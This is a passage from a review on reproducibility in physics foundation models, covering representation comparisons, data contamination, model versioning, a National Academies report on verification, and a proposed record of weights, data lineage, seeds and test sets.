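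They had used a stricter test, measuring how well a linear formula can rebuild one model's features from another's. Their error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and about 1 for a useless one. It averaged 0.66 with one formula for all the data, and 0.37 with a separate formula for each small neighbourhood. Since the features have a total variance of 1, an error of 0.66 leaves about 0.66², or 44%, of the variance unexplained. Models that share a little over half of their variance can look similar by one standard and distinct by another. Chorna and colleagues do not find the differences surprising, since a model could put the energy in one feature and fill the rest with unrelated information.

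The most important result for physicists concerns unfamiliar structures, on which Edamadaka and colleagues found that nearly all the models predicted poorly yet represented almost the same information. The team used information imbalance, which measures how well distances in one representation predict those in another, and concluded that the models had collapsed onto a shared representation that lacks key chemical features. Agreement between models can therefore mean that they are all missing the same information. This is also a reason for caution about Li and Walsh's proposal, as described in *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), to use a structure's distance from a space common to seven potentials as a warning that the structure is unfamiliar. The review describes this as a promising screening tool, not a proven measure of uncertainty.

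In collider physics, this work has only begun. Cai, Hallin and colleagues compared jet models pretrained with three different objectives (*What can representation geometry reveal about collider foundation models?*, 2026). They used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which is computed by finding the matching between two sets of points that best preserves the distances within each set. Preliminary results show some common structure and some differences that depend on the objective. All the models were trained on the same simulated jets, so the common structure could come from the simulator. It would be better evidence about nature if it also appeared in models trained on real jets or on a different simulation.

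### Contaminated tests and changing models

A model scores too well when it is tested on data it was trained on. This is harder to avoid with a foundation model, because its pretraining data may combine many collections, and the same galaxy or simulation can appear in several of them. The overlap can also bias the physics result. Suppose a network overestimates a quantity by 0.4 on new galaxies but by only 0.1 on galaxies from its pretraining data. A physicist who measures the error on the pretraining galaxies will subtract only 0.1 from the estimate for new galaxies and publish a value that is 0.3 too high.

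Hsu and colleagues avoided this overlap in the upsilon analysis by keeping the real collisions from the bump region out of EveNet's training. When overlap is unavoidable, researchers can repeat the test on other data. Chorna and colleagues did so because one of their potentials, PET-MAD, had been trained on the collection they used for comparison and was the best at rebuilding the others' features. PET-MAD's results were similar on a second collection, so the overlap probably didn't explain its lead.

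Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share training data, as the different sizes of OmniLearned do. Edamadaka and colleagues found that, on familiar materials, models with different architectures but the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture but different data.

Using one simulator for both training and validation causes a similar problem, because the test events contain the same mistakes as the training events. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues add that a model can pass every available test of fit while producing the right distributions by the wrong process. Validating with a second simulator, as ATLAS did for its main background, shows how much the result depends on the choice of simulator, but it can miss mistakes that both simulators share.

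Different versions of a model can also share a name. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) lists several versions of the potential MACE. Later versions added a term that pushes atoms apart at very short distances, and another is an earlier model fine-tuned on different data. Two versions could give different answers in a high-pressure simulation, so naming MACE without the version is not enough to reproduce a result. If a company hosts a model and then withdraws it, nobody outside the company can rerun the analysis.

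### The National Academies on verification and proprietary weights

*Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), part of a US National Academies report on foundation models for the Department of Energy, examines whether the methods scientists use to verify and validate simulations, and to quantify their uncertainty, still work for foundation models. It counts consistency with physical principles as part of verifying a foundation model. The report's committee concluded that the existing methods do not carry over directly and that equivalent methods for foundation models do not exist. It recommends that the department lead the development of new ones and set standard protocols for training, documenting and reproducing models.

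The committee also expects AI to require more physical experiments, because only experiments can settle whether a prediction is right. Until better methods exist, the committee would allow foundation models in exploratory research and in advisory roles, but not to control reactors or power grids. A model that fails validation in one regime can stay in use in regimes where the evidence supports it.

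The committee says that secret weights, restricted data and closed software often prevent rigorous checking of proprietary models. It does not advise the department to avoid companies, since they supply computing power and expertise. It suggests agreements that settle access in advance, and secure facilities where approved people can check a model without releasing it. These arrangements would make it possible to rerun the trained model, but retraining it would still require the data and the training recipe.

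The National Academies ask for a "reproducibility dossier" with each model, covering the origin of its data, the random seeds, the hardware and software, and the exact version of the code. They also want a stated limit on how much results may differ between machines. Fixed seeds make a run repeatable, but they don't show how much the result would vary with other seeds, so a group should record the seeds and also repeat the run with different ones.

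### What a paper should publish

The errors described above suggest a record with five parts:

- **Weights:** the exact files before and after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can discard information, with a checksum that reveals any later change.
- **Data lineage:** the source and version of every dataset, including those used in pretraining, the simulator settings, and a search for overlap with the analysed sample.
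- **Seeds:** the physics result from every retraining, with a note of whether pretraining was repeated or only fine-tuning.
- **Adaptation steps:** which layers the team trained, at what learning rate and for how long, and which other settings it tried.
- **Frozen test sets:** the list of test events, fixed before the team chose its final model, and the model's output for each one.

The two groups that fine-tuned the orbit transformer used learning rates that differed by a factor of five, which may explain part of their disagreement. Other physicists can check the later steps of an analysis without running the network if they have its outputs for individual events.

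Two recent studies come fairly close to this standard.

| Part of the record | Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues | Borrell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Code and checkpoints released | Links to all models, plus their embeddings |
| Data lineage | Public IceCube simulation | Public sets of matched galaxies |
| Seeds | Four dictionaries on one backbone | Existing models, not retrained |
| Adaptation steps | Dictionary settings tried and chosen | None, since all models stayed frozen |
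| Test sets | Separate events for finding, validating and altering features | Ten-fold cross-validation for the probes |

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues retrained only the dictionaries, so their work cannot show what would change if the backbone were pretrained again. Borrell and colleagues identify models by their names in an online repository. A model's owner can replace the files under the same name, so adding checksums would make the record more reliable.

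Smaller networks can be trained repeatedly with different seeds to measure how much the result varies. *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026) reports the minimum, mean, standard deviation and maximum of the error over ten training runs on each of four datasets. On one dataset, the worst run's error (0.32%) was twice the best run's (0.16%). Pretraining a large backbone ten times would take far more compute, but a group could repeat the pretraining of a smaller version to estimate the variation.

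If a collaboration keeps a trained model's weights internal, outsiders can't rerun the analysis, because nobody can rebuild 460 million weights from a description. Large collaborations may still object to releasing them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that asked for the fit parameters behind a result from LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. An expert dismissed the request because the collaboration normally keeps such files internal. That is defensible for a conventional fit, since another physicist can rebuild a bell curve from its description in the paper.
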